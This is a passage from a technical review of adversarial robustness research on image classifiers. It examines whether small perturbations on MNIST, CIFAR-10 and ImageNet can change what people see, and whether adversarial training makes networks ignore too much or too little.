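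Tramèr and colleagues also use the problem to explain ordinary adversarial examples. They claim that the most accurate classifier on the cleaned-up data relies on the many noisy numbers, so an attacker can defeat it with tiny changes to all of them. This does not follow from the definitions. The labelling errors are independent of the input, so the other numbers add no information beyond x₁, and the most accurate classifier doesn't need to use them. The claim is more plausible for a variant they mention in a footnote, in which x₁ is hard for some kinds of classifier to learn. The argument about x₂ doesn't depend on this claim.

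On MNIST, they suggest the number of pixels above 0.5 as a feature like x₂. It predicts 8s fairly well in this data set, though it is presumably a poor guide to whether a shape is an 8 in general. Nearly all pixels start close to 0 or 1, so under a budget of 0.4 almost none cross 0.5 and the count barely changes. Yet 0.4 is enough to draw the grey strokes that people read as another digit.

The accuracy of certified models on new digits, together with the human labels, is strong evidence that MNIST contains over-robust features. This evidence doesn't show which features the networks use, and the pixel count is only an illustration.

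The artificial problem also has an abrupt threshold at a budget of 0.5. Below it, the classifier that uses x₁ remains the better one, so the problem does not explain why small training budgets would cause harm. Yet networks trained at a budget of about 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

A calculation by Bhagoji and colleagues suggests a more gradual mechanism. They consider two classes whose features follow bell curves with the same spread and opposite averages. If all features are independent and equally noisy, the best classifier against an L∞ attacker weights each feature by its average minus the budget. It gives zero weight to any feature whose average is smaller than the budget, because the attacker can remove the difference between the classes in that feature.

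Suppose people use a feature with averages of ±0.5, and the data set also contains a spurious one with averages of ±1. Without an attacker, the best weights are 0.5 and 1, a ratio of 1 to 2. At a budget of 0.1 they are 0.4 and 0.9, and at 0.4 they are 0.1 and 0.6, a ratio of 1 to 6. At 0.5 the weight on the feature that people use reaches zero. The classifier thus starts to rely relatively more on the spurious feature as soon as the budget rises above zero. This is consistent with the results at small budgets, although neural networks trained on digits are far from this idealized case.

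### Varying the training data

If over-robust features arise because the data vary too little, adding variation should weaken them. Data augmentation does this by adding copies of the training images, altered in ways known not to change the class. In the artificial problem, one would replace x₂ and the noisy numbers with random values, so that only x₁ predicted the class. At a budget of 0.99 an attacker can erase x₁, so no classifier could do better than 50%, and the low score would be a sign that the budget was too large.

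Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST. They trained networks against an attacker who first rotates and shifts a digit slightly and then adds an L∞ perturbation, with budgets from 0 to 0.4. For each training digit, they drew ten random combinations of rotation and shift, ran 40 steps of projected gradient descent from each, and trained on the most damaging result. At test time, they tried every rotation and shift available to the attacker, with 100 steps for each.

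Training became harder as the budget grew. At budgets of 0.25 and above, the networks learned only if training started at 0.2 and raised the budget by 0.05 every five passes through the data. Robust accuracy against the combined attack also fell as the budget increased. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this, because a network can succeed at a large budget only by keeping the original label for altered images that people would label differently. The more varied the digits, the more often this requires conflicting labels for the same image.

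Augmentation made the networks agree with people more often on the invariance adversarial examples at a perturbation budget of 0.4, but those trained with large budgets still agreed less often than an undefended network.

The test also favoured augmentation, because the training attacker used rotation and shifting, two of the operations Tramèr and colleagues had used to make their invariance images. Augmentation might help less against images made in other ways.

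Rotating and shifting images also adds only part of the variation that the data set lacks. A rotated 5 is still a complete 5 in full ink. The images that people relabelled at a perturbation budget of 0.4 have the faint strokes of a new digit over the weakened strokes of the old one, and no rotation or shift of an MNIST digit produces such an image.

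## When people change their answer on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

People gave a different label to about a fifth of the MNIST digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered with an algorithm within an L∞ budget of 0.3. The usual budgets for photographs are ten to twenty times smaller, but changes within the CIFAR-10 budget can still alter what a person sees in a few of every hundred images. On ImageNet, the clear cases involve budgets well above the usual one.

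A growing perturbation can cross three thresholds. It becomes visible when a person comparing the altered image with the original notices a difference. The image becomes ambiguous when people no longer reliably give it the original class but don't agree on another. Its class has changed when people agree on a new one. Robust accuracy uses the original label, so it becomes unreliable once images are ambiguous, whereas an invariance adversarial example requires the class to change.

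Some perturbations, such as random noise, can make a photograph unreadable without ever reaching the third threshold.

### Noticing a change

Sen and colleagues measured only the first threshold. Their participants strengthened patterns laid over photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and could look back at the original at any time. Two of the ten patterns came from attacks on an ordinary ImageNet network.

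For the fast gradient sign pattern on the panda, the median participant noticed a difference when the average change per pixel value was about 4/255, the customary ImageNet budget (a total of 1,068,581 on the 0 to 255 scale, across 268,203 values). For the projected gradient descent pattern on the macaw, the median was an L2 size of about 4.1, or roughly 2/255 per value. A perturbation within the customary budget can therefore be visible to someone who has the original for comparison. Many participants never noticed a change to a single red value, even at 128/255.

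Participants did not have to name the animal, so these results do not show where the other two thresholds lie. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter asked people about categories in 2018, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 thumbnails. According to Sen and colleagues, Sharif's team found that people may categorize two altered versions of a thumbnail differently even when both are the same L0, L2 or L∞ distance from the original. The other two thresholds, like the first, therefore depend on more than the size of the change.

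### A predicted ceiling on CIFAR-10

By early 2024, the best models classified nearly all clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only about 71% of them under AutoAttack at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied whether larger models and more training data could close this gap.

They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million adjustable parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, which they made with generative models. Then they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss (the error measure that training reduces) from its number of parameters N and the number of training images D:

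$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the data grow, but E remains. B and E depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones, and for a perfect match E is 0.48. To convert loss into accuracy, they fitted a straight line to their trained networks' results: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. A loss of 0.48 gives 89.8%, so the predicted ceiling is about 90%, even with unlimited computing power. They also estimated that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the chips then used to train large models.

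The ceiling is uncertain. They also fitted a second formula, in which E is 0.52, and the same line converts this to 86.8%. For images as good as those from one of their best generators, both formulas give a ceiling of about 84%. Their best network reached 74%, so all these figures are extrapolations well beyond anything they trained. E is the part of the loss that more parameters and data do not remove, and the fit cannot identify its cause.

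### Labelling the images that beat the best model

To look for a cause, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the images that their best network got wrong. This network has 366 million parameters, and they trained it on 500 million samples. It scored 93.68% on clean test images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, about 3 points above the previous record. Under AutoAttack, it failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images.

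Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these 2,629 images, choosing one of the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. They also labelled the clean versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI that accepts images, also labelled the attacked versions, giving 44.12% of them their original label.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. This left 727 invalid adversarial images. For 39% of these, the network and a majority of the raters gave the same wrong label. The researchers call these images deceptive, because they clearly show an object of another class, and call the remaining invalid images ambiguous. In the paper's examples of deceptive images, a cat has become a bird and a horse has become a dog.

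| Test images | Number | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| Network right under attack | 7,371 | 73.7% |
| Network wrong, original class still recognisable | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Network wrong, image ambiguous | about 443 | 4.4% |
| Network wrong, image clearly shows another class | about 284 | 2.8% |

The average person gave the original label to about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images. If people labelled the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for the average person to 96.46%. The human estimate is below 100% because people mislabelled about 17% of the valid attacked images.

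Invalid images can also appear during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that the weaker ten-step training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training would still label this image "horse".

### What three raters can establish

The study is good evidence that a perturbation of 8/255 can change what a CIFAR-10 photograph shows. For roughly 284 images, at least two people agreed with the network on a new class, which is hard to explain by carelessness. Bartoldson and colleagues also put some of the images online as a quiz so that others could judge them.

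The percentages are less certain. The three raters came from the research team and knew that an attack had altered the images. They saw the clean version of each image right after labelling the attacked one, so they could learn how the attack tends to disguise a class. This probably made them better than newcomers at recovering the original label, so 727 would be too low. But they had to pick a class even when they saw none, and with so few raters a single vote often decides whether an image is valid. GPT-4 also votes, so its vote and that of one unsure person are enough to make an image valid. Even two of the three people agreeing is only 67%, just below the 70% agreement that Tramèr and colleagues required for a new label on MNIST.

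People would have made some of these errors without the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the clean ones. People therefore scored about 85% on the clean versions if the 25% is a proportion, or 89% if it means percentage points, so they mislabelled 300 to 400 of these images before any attack. The network also mislabels 632 of the images without an attack, and some of these are probably hard for people too. About 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points of human error therefore come from images that were already difficult. The paper attributes the whole error to invalid images, but it counts only 7.3% of the test set as invalid.

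The 90.46% figure is also neither an upper nor a lower limit on human accuracy. The attack searched for changes that fool the network, and the researchers note that an attack aimed at people might give a different result. The raters also did not look at the 7,371 images that the network got right. The match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling of 90% is therefore weaker support than it looks, since it compares human accuracy on images made to fool a particular network with a hypothetical network's accuracy on images made to fool that network itself.

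None of the 2,629 images is an invariance adversarial example for the attacked network, because that network did not give any of them its original label. On the deceptive images, the network changed its label in the same way as people did, which counts as an error in robust accuracy. A deceptive image would be an invariance adversarial example only for another model that labels the clean photograph correctly and keeps that label on the altered image. The study shows that the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows invariance adversarial examples, but it doesn't measure how often models wrongly keep the original label.

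### Larger photographs

ImageNet photographs usually have many more pixels than CIFAR-10 images. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used pictures of 224 by 224 pixels in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. The largest possible L2 distance between two pictures of this size is about 388, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. People's answers are stable under random perturbations up to a size of about 30, and researchers had generally assumed that they were also stable under every other perturbation of that size.

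To test this assumption, they used projected gradient descent, guided by a neural network, to search for perturbations to a photograph. Each perturbation had to stay within the budget and move the network's prediction either away from the original class or towards a chosen one. They then showed the resulting pictures for 200 milliseconds each to 119 online participants, who picked one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or insect.

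With an L2 budget of 30 and a guide network adversarially trained at a budget of 3, participants no longer named the original class in about 90% of their answers. When the guide was an ordinary network, their answers hardly changed. When the perturbation was aimed at a chosen class, participants picked that class in 60% of cases, against 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target class within the same budget had no effect on people, so the perturbation has to be well chosen to work.

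The choice of starting picture mattered less. The targeted attack succeeded in 51% of cases when it started from photographs of the same animals from other sources, 55% when it started from arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% when it started from pure noise.

The 90% is the share of answers that no longer name the original class, and the 60% is the share that name a particular new class. Not naming the original class shows that the image is at least ambiguous, but participants could not answer "none of these", so some of the 90% may be guesses. The 60% is better evidence of a change of class because it is far above chance and those answers name a specific class. Both are shares of answers, not of images. Some images may have had as few as two participants, which is too few to tell how many images would meet a 70% rule.

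#### Fooling people or changing the class

Elsayed and colleagues had earlier shown adversarially perturbed ImageNet photographs to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast random patterns. Participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers computed perturbations with an L∞ size of 32/255 to fool ten ordinary networks at once, after adding a layer to the front of each network that imitates how the eye blurs the edges of a scene.

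People made more mistakes on the attacked photographs than on clean ones. They also made more mistakes on the attacked photographs than on ones with the same perturbation added upside down, so a general loss of image quality does not explain the effect. In another condition, which used a slightly larger budget of 40/255, neither answer option was correct. For example, participants might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the target class more often than chance.

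Elsayed and colleagues then asked whether they had fooled people or had changed the class of the image. They concluded that they had fooled people, because someone with unlimited time generally still saw the original class. They added that anyone who wanted to fool people who have no time limit would need a better source of true labels than human judgment.

Two later studies raise the question of whether people who change their answer are making a mistake or the true class has changed. Bartoldson and colleagues let raters work at their own pace, and the raters still gave many images a new class. Gaziv and colleagues varied the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds and found little difference, though 800 milliseconds is still a short look. They describe their result as a disruption of human perception, which treats the original class as the right answer. But if the oracle is a group of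 people who look at the image, as in the definition of an invariance adversarial example, a stable new answer means that the true class has changed. The oracle reading is more consistent, because what an image shows does not depend on the image it was made from.

### Why the attacked model matters

An L∞ budget of 32/255 allows a larger perturbation than an L2 budget of 30, since changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by 32/255 gives an L2 size of about 49. Yet Elsayed and colleagues' perturbations at 32/255 generally left the class intact, while Gaziv and colleagues' perturbations at 30 mostly changed it. The main reason is probably that the attacks targeted different models.

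*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* uses a simple problem to show why the target matters. Each input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time, and many weak features that are mostly noise. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature barely helps to identify the class, but the average of all 10,000 identifies it more than 99% of the time.

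Ordinary training therefore favours the weak features. An attacker can fool the resulting model by moving each one by 0.06, which is tiny compared with the noise, without changing the strong feature. Adversarial training favours the strong feature because it remains reliable under any change smaller than 1, so an attacker has to move it by 1 or more to fool the model. If the strong feature corresponds to something people look at, such as the shape of an animal's head, a successful attack on this model also changes what people see.

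Real photographs seem to behave in a similar way. The same paper compares attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, using budgets large enough to make the changes visible, about 8 times the training budget on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on a reduced ImageNet. Images from attacks on the ordinary networks looked like noisy versions of the originals, while those from attacks on the adversarially trained networks had recognisable features of another class and often looked like examples of it. These descriptions are the researchers' own visual impressions.

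Gaziv and colleagues kept the starting photographs, perturbation budgets and network design the same and varied only how robust the guide was. Guides trained at an L2 budget of 3 changed people's answers most, followed by those trained at 10 and then those trained at 1, so training at a larger budget doesn't always make a better guide. Networks trained under the L∞ norm were weaker guides than those trained under L2. Even the best guide was more sensitive than people, who typically needed about twice the perturbation size for the same effect.

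Attacks on ordinary networks can succeed with patterns that have nothing to do with the objects in the picture. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) added the kind of patterns that computer graphics programs use to imitate natural textures. A single pattern could fool a classifier on up to 90% of a data set, a rate that counts the classifier's errors, not people's. In one example, the classifier labelled a tabby cat a "shower curtain". Because the same pattern is added to every photograph, it is very unlikely to draw a convincing new object in each one.

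The ball around a photograph contains the same images whichever model an attacker uses. An attack on an ordinary network returns only faint noise when that is enough to fool the network, so the result doesn't show that the ball is free of images people would relabel. Such images can go unnoticed for years, until someone trains a model robust enough to guide the search to them. As models improve, these invalid images will probably also make up a growing share of the remaining failures, which affects how to interpret high scores.

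### Evidence by budget

None of these studies reports how often the class changes at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, and the change that turned a goldfinch into a pineapple exceeded that budget. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether 4/255 is too large.

CIFAR-10 may be more vulnerable partly because its budget is twice as large and a 32 by 32 pixel picture has so little detail. The table lists the thresholds that people crossed at each budget. "Inspection" means the researchers judged the images themselves without running a study.

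| Data set | Norm | Budget | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 8/255 | ambiguous or changed in class, for some images | Three raters and GPT-4: 7.3% of test images invalid, 2.8% clearly another class (Bartoldson and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 0.125 (about 32/255) | changed in class | Inspection of attacks on robust networks (*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*) |
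| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 4.7 | changed in class | Inspection, same paper |
| ImageNet | L∞ | about 4/255 | visible | Median of 42 participants, for one attack pattern on one photograph (Sen and colleagues) |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 32/255 | visible | 38 people made more errors after a very brief look, but the class generally stayed the same with unlimited time (Elsayed and colleagues) |
| ImageNet | L2 | 19 and 22 | changed in class | Two photographs with the main object replaced, inspection (Tramèr and colleagues) |
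| ImageNet, nine broad classes | L2 | 30 | ambiguous or changed in class | 119 people: about 90% of answers left the original class, 60% named the chosen target (Gaziv and colleagues) |
| ImageNet, nine broad classes | L∞ | 0.25 (about 64/255) | changed in class | Inspection of attacks on robust networks (*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*) |
| ImageNet, nine broad classes | L2 | 40 | changed in class | Inspection, same paper |

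## Whether adversarial training makes networks more invariant overall

When an image is changed enough that people would relabel it, a model that ignores the change mislabels it. On MNIST, networks trained at larger perturbation budgets agreed with people less often about altered digits, which suggests that adversarial training makes networks ignore too much. But networks trained without it also ignore a great deal, and several studies have found that adversarial training brings a network's hidden features (the numbers that its inner layers compute) closer to what people see. These findings seem to conflict partly because some studies compare hidden features while others compare only labels, and some limit the size of the change while others don't.

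### What ordinary networks leave out

Most networks discard some information at every layer, which makes it hard to find out what they ignore. The invertible network that Jacobsen and colleagues ran backwards in 2018 to make metamers keeps all the information until its last step, because its final layer has as many numbers as the image has pixel values. The classifier uses only the logits, which are 10 of these numbers for MNIST and 1,000 for ImageNet. The researchers call the rest nuisance variables. The network is about as accurate as a standard ResNet-18, mislabeling 29.5% of ImageNet validation photographs compared with 30.4% for the ResNet.

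Replacing an image's nuisance variables with another image's makes it look like the other image, so these variables hold most of what people see, although the classifier does not use them. The paper's abstract describes this as changing an image's content without changing the network's hidden activations, but only the logits can stay the same. The network is invertible, so two images with the same values across a whole layer would be the same image.

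An ordinary ResNet is not invertible, so the researchers attacked one by gradient descent. They adjusted images for 3,000 steps, with no limit on the size of the change, until the 1,000 logits nearly matched those of an unrelated photograph. This also worked, so the failure is not limited to invertible networks.

They also trained an invertible network to tell apart two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10. It classified all 100,000 held-out points correctly, yet they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its answer. A second classifier, trained on the nuisance variables, did not make this mistake, so the network had kept the information needed to separate the spheres, but its answer did not depend on that information.

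### Why the training loss allows it

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error in training, which penalizes a network for giving the correct label a low probability. Reducing this loss increases the mutual information between the logits and the label, the number of bits the logits provide about the label. With ten equally common classes, the label contains only about 3.3 bits. Once a few features of the image supply all of these bits, the loss does not encourage the network to use other features.

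Write y for the label, x for the image, z_s for the logits and z_n for the nuisance variables. Since an invertible network loses nothing, the information in the image splits in two ways:

$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n\mid z_s)=I(y;z_n)+I(y;z_s\mid z_n)$$

Ordinary training raises the first term, I(y; z_s), until the logits contain all the information about the label. But I(y; z_n) can stay high, because the nuisance variables may contain the same information. For example, the logits might depend on a digit's background while the nuisance variables encode its shape. Changing only the shape would then change the digit people see but not the logits.

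Their remedy is a loss that removes the second copy. An extra classifier learns to predict the label from the nuisance variables, while the network learns to classify from the logits and to make the extra classifier fail. If no classifier could predict the label from the nuisance variables, all the class information would have to be in the logits. They prove that the logits then keep all the available information about the label when the data change, provided that the change does not make the nuisance variables more informative and that the logits and nuisance variables contain no extra information in combination.

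On MNIST, the new loss left test error almost unchanged, at 0.38% compared with 0.39% before, but raised the extra classifier's error from 0.34% to 27.7%. Swapping nuisance variables now changed the style of a digit but not which digit it was. An error of 27.7% is still far below the 90% that guessing would give, so the nuisance variables still contained a lot of information about the label, although the proof assumes they contain none.

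The researchers also added shortcuts to MNIST. In one version, the position of a single bright pixel at the edge of the image identified the digit. In the other, each digit had its own type of background texture. The test images lacked the pixel or had random textures. Networks that made almost no errors on the training images misclassified up to 87.8% of the test images. For the invertible network, the new loss cut the test error from 57.1% to 34.7% without the pixel, and from 73.7% to 60.0% with random textures. The paper reports larger gains, of about 38 and 28 points, but it gets them by comparing this network with an ordinary ResNet, so they combine the effects of the loss and the network design.

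None of these networks had adversarial training. Excessive invariance is therefore the starting condition, and adversarial training could make it better or worse.

### What adversarial training does to hidden features

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared the hidden features of ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. They used the layer just before the logits, which they call the representation R. They took two photographs, x₁ and x₂, and changed the first until its features matched those of the second:

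$$x_1' = x_1+\arg\min_{\delta}\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

With an ordinary network, x₁′ still looked like x₁, although its features were almost identical to those of x₂. With a network adversarially trained under the L2 norm, x₁′ looked like x₂. This held for different starting images, and also when x₂ belonged to a class missing from the training data or was a structured random pattern.

The researchers then limited the size of δ. A small change was enough to match the ordinary network's features closely, but they could not closely match the adversarially trained network's features until the limit was far above the training budget. Training at a small budget had therefore changed how the network responded to images well outside the balls it was trained on.

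They explain this by treating adversarial training as a way to choose what a network ignores. If people ignore all the changes within the budget, a network that learns to ignore them will share more of people's invariances. But if the budget is large enough to include a change that turns a 3 into a 5, the same training teaches the network an invariance that people do not have.

In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) trained a simple generator that mirrors the structure of the network. They also found that images can be reconstructed better from adversarially robust features than from standard ones.

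The comparison by Engstrom and colleagues has two limitations. The researchers judged the resemblance themselves, and a robust network might still have pairs of unlike images with the same features that gradient descent doesn't find.

### Asking people about matched features

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed people images that had been matched to natural photographs. They made each image by adjusting random noise until a network's activations at one chosen layer nearly equalled those for the photograph. They kept the image only if the match was far closer than that between random pairs of images and the network gave the image and the photograph the same label. Matching one layer also matches all later layers, because these receive the same input.

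In two experiments, with 22 and 21 participants, people sorted such metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks, they recognised metamers from early layers, but their accuracy fell at later layers and came close to chance at the last ones. Two networks for recognising spoken words gave the same pattern when 20 people listened to metamers and tried to identify the word. Networks trained without labels failed in the same way, so cross-entropy training on labels cannot be the only cause.

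Feather and colleagues found that some changes to a network's design or training made its metamers easier for people to recognise, and Reznik and colleagues cite this study as evidence that adversarial training can improve a network's correspondence with human vision. But metamers from late layers remained much less recognisable than natural images in every network tested, and a network's resistance to adversarial attacks did not fully predict how recognisable its metamers were. How well people recognised a network's metamers depended largely on how well other networks recognised them, which suggests that each network ignores some things that people and other networks do not.

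Many late-layer metamers look like noise. They demonstrate that a network's features can stay the same when the object is no longer visible, whereas an invariance adversarial example must show an object of another class.

### How widely a class spreads

Invariance can be measured from hidden features, or from how varied the images are that a network confidently assigns to one class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all images it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and changing the image until the network's confidence passed 90%.

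They measured the spread of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on of the samples along their main directions:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

The ratio is 3 if the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in others, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation is in one direction. The second measure estimates dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours. It gives only a lower bound for widely spread sets, because a reliable estimate would need far more samples.

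| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 to 24 |
| Confident images, ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Confident images, most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the ordinary network's samples spread in almost every possible direction. The paper's main comparison, 3,060 against about 20, uses a different measure for each number. Using the participation ratio for both gives a larger gap, 3,060 against 10.

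Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional sets. The search, which began at random noise, also had to move samples farther to reach these sets. The squared L2 distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and fell towards zero as the dimension rose. Salvatore and colleagues think this explains ordinary adversarial examples, because if the "cat" set spreads in nearly every direction, every photograph of a dog is close to some image that the network confidently labels "cat".

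The samples became recognisable only at higher robust accuracy. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced noise-like samples, with participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016 depending on the class. Three sets of samples from a network with 71% robust accuracy had ratios of 140, 133 and 80 and showed recognisable horses, dogs and deer. The researchers found the same relation between robustness and dimension on ImageNet, where an ordinary network's samples had a ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528.

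This is good evidence that adversarial training reduces one kind of invariance, but the reported numbers are not strictly dimensions. If a network is 95% confident in an image, it is also more than 90% confident in every image close enough to it, so for any such network the set extends at least slightly in all 3,072 directions. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread. The samples begin as noise, which spreads evenly, and they are still mostly noise if the search ends after a tiny step. The findings about dimension and distance are therefore less independent than they appear.

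The 90% threshold also excludes many real cat images from a robust network's "cat" set, because robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence to test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often assign 95% or more. Some of the fall in dimension may therefore reflect lower confidence rather than a change in the boundary between classes.

The comparison with people is also indirect, because the low figure describes the photographs in a data set. People would also call a cartoon, a noisy photograph or a recoloured picture a cat, so the set of all images they accept as cats must be more varied than those photographs. We can still safely say that an ordinary network's set is much too wide, since samples from it look like noise.

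### Large changes that keep the label

Borji's attack turns a CIFAR-10 photograph into coloured noise. He tested whether adversarial training stops a network from giving the noise the same label as the photograph. Before running his five-person pilot, he used other networks as stand-ins for people, including a VGG-11 he had trained separately. He compared the attacked images with images that had random noise of the same L2 size added.

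| L2 size of change | Attacked network | VGG-11, attacked images | VGG-11, random noise | People, attacked images | People, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 85% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 96.5% | 54% | 88% | 81% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 20% | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 64% | 15% | 37% | 44% |
| 16 | 100% | 48.5% | 14.5% | 8% | 5% |

The figures show how often each gave the original class. VGG-11 is a poor substitute for people, since at a size of 16 it recognised nearly half of the attacked images, while people recognised 8%. It did far worse with random noise than with the attack, whereas people did about equally badly with both. The human groups were small, but their results match the network comparison on the main point, which is that the attacked network kept its label well past the point where the picture had become hard to recognise.

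Adversarial training did not prevent the attack. A network with 74% accuracy on clean images and 45% robust accuracy kept the original label on every attacked image at the largest size. JPEG compression and random resizing did not help much either. Across the defences, Borji reports a correlation of about −0.02 between robust accuracy and resistance to his attack. This correlation means little because the attack almost always succeeded, so resistance hardly varied.

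The 100% success rate shows that robust networks can keep a label under very large changes to an image, but not that they are wrong to do so. The attack succeeds if the label stays the same and the image moves far enough. A different photograph of a frog would meet both conditions, and "frog" would be right. People rated images made from the ordinary network, not from the adversarially trained one. Since attacks on robust networks tend to add recognisable features, the images made from the adversarially trained network might still have shown the original class.

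Borji also examined the hidden features. A detector that measured their distance from the features of clean images flagged every image attacked on the ordinary network, while detectors based on the network's confidence flagged none. The attack had therefore moved the features far without changing the label. An attacker who also kept the features near their usual range could avoid the feature-based detector while keeping the label on at least 99% of images. This also worked against the adversarially trained network.

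### Pictures that divide robust networks

Two networks that are robust at the same perturbation budget can still classify pictures far from any training image differently. Reznik and colleagues looked for such pictures with BigGAN, a network that generates images from random numbers and a class setting. An evolutionary search adjusted these inputs until one robust classifier confidently labeled the picture, say, "lion" and another labeled it "race car". Because the generated pictures still looked like objects, people could usually choose between the two labels. Ten people judged each picture.

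The design guarantees that the four networks agree with people half the time on average, but it does not determine the result for any single network. When the researchers simulated people whose choices followed one network's probabilities, that network matched the simulated choices 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. No network came close to that in the real data. Even on pictures that all ten people labelled alike, each of the four networks agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

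Each of the four networks agreed with people much more often on pictures made to target the other networks, at 64.6% to 72.0%. So much of the disagreement was specific to the network the search targeted, as in the metamer study. A substantial gap remains, because the majority answer of other people predicted an individual's answer about 86% of the time.

The study had no ordinary networks for comparison, but Reznik and colleagues describe earlier work in which Golan and colleagues made images that a robust network and an ordinary one classified differently. People tended to agree with the robust network. When two robust networks disagreed about an image, people often could not recognise anything in it.

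Greater robustness also does not reliably go with greater similarity to people. Among 17 other robust networks, Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between robust accuracy and agreement with participants. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 118 networks on tests of similarity to human and animal vision and on accuracy under AutoAttack. Average similarity to recorded brain responses explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. Average similarity to behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest budget, and the relation was not significant at the two larger ones. The largest budget was only 1/255. The networks also differed in much more than training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

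### Separating features from labels

Adversarial training can make a network's hidden features less invariant to changes that matter while making its predicted label more invariant near the training images. This can happen with the two-pixel images, which are "bright" if the left pixel is at least 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. Suppose again that every training image has a left pixel of 0.3 or 0.9 and a right pixel of 0.

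An ordinary network might use the sum of the two pixels as its only hidden feature, and answer "bright" if the sum is at least 0.5. This network is fragile, because raising both pixels of a dark training image by 0.1 changes its answer but not the true class. Its feature is also too invariant, because an image with pixels 0.9 and 0 has the same sum as one with pixels 0.2 and 0.7, though the first is bright and the second dark. But these images are 0.7 apart under the L∞ norm. Within 0.3 of a training image, the network makes no invariance errors, because the sum is at least 0.5 whenever the left pixel is.

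Adversarial training at a budget just under 0.3 would rule out this network, but it would allow one that uses only the left pixel and outputs "bright" above 0.6, halfway between the two kinds of training image. The second network uses exactly the feature people use, so two images with the same feature value always have the same true class. Yet if the left pixel of a dark image rises from 0.3 to 0.55, people call the image bright and the network still classifies it as dark. The better feature does not prevent this mistake, because the training budget put the boundary between the labels in the wrong place.

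The budget also doesn't constrain the label farther from the training images. A third network could copy the second one except when the right pixel is above 0.5, where it always answers "bright". It would be just as robust at the same budget, but it would disagree with the second network about every dark image with a high right pixel. Real robust networks disagree about the generated pictures in the same way. Reznik and colleagues argue that adversarial training directly constrains a network's answers only in small neighbourhoods of natural images. The changes that Engstrom and colleagues found far from the training images are a side effect of the learned features, and they need not correct the label everywhere.

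With a budget just under 0.2, training would still rule out the network that adds the pixels, but it would allow one that uses the left pixel with the correct boundary at 0.5. This suggests that a small budget can improve the features without forcing invariance errors. However, the MNIST networks trained at about 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did, so this may not hold in practice. None of these studies measured the hidden features of the same networks across training budgets on digits that people had relabelled, so it is unclear whether those networks' features lost the new strokes or kept them while the networks still gave the old label.

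## What robust accuracy beyond the training budget shows

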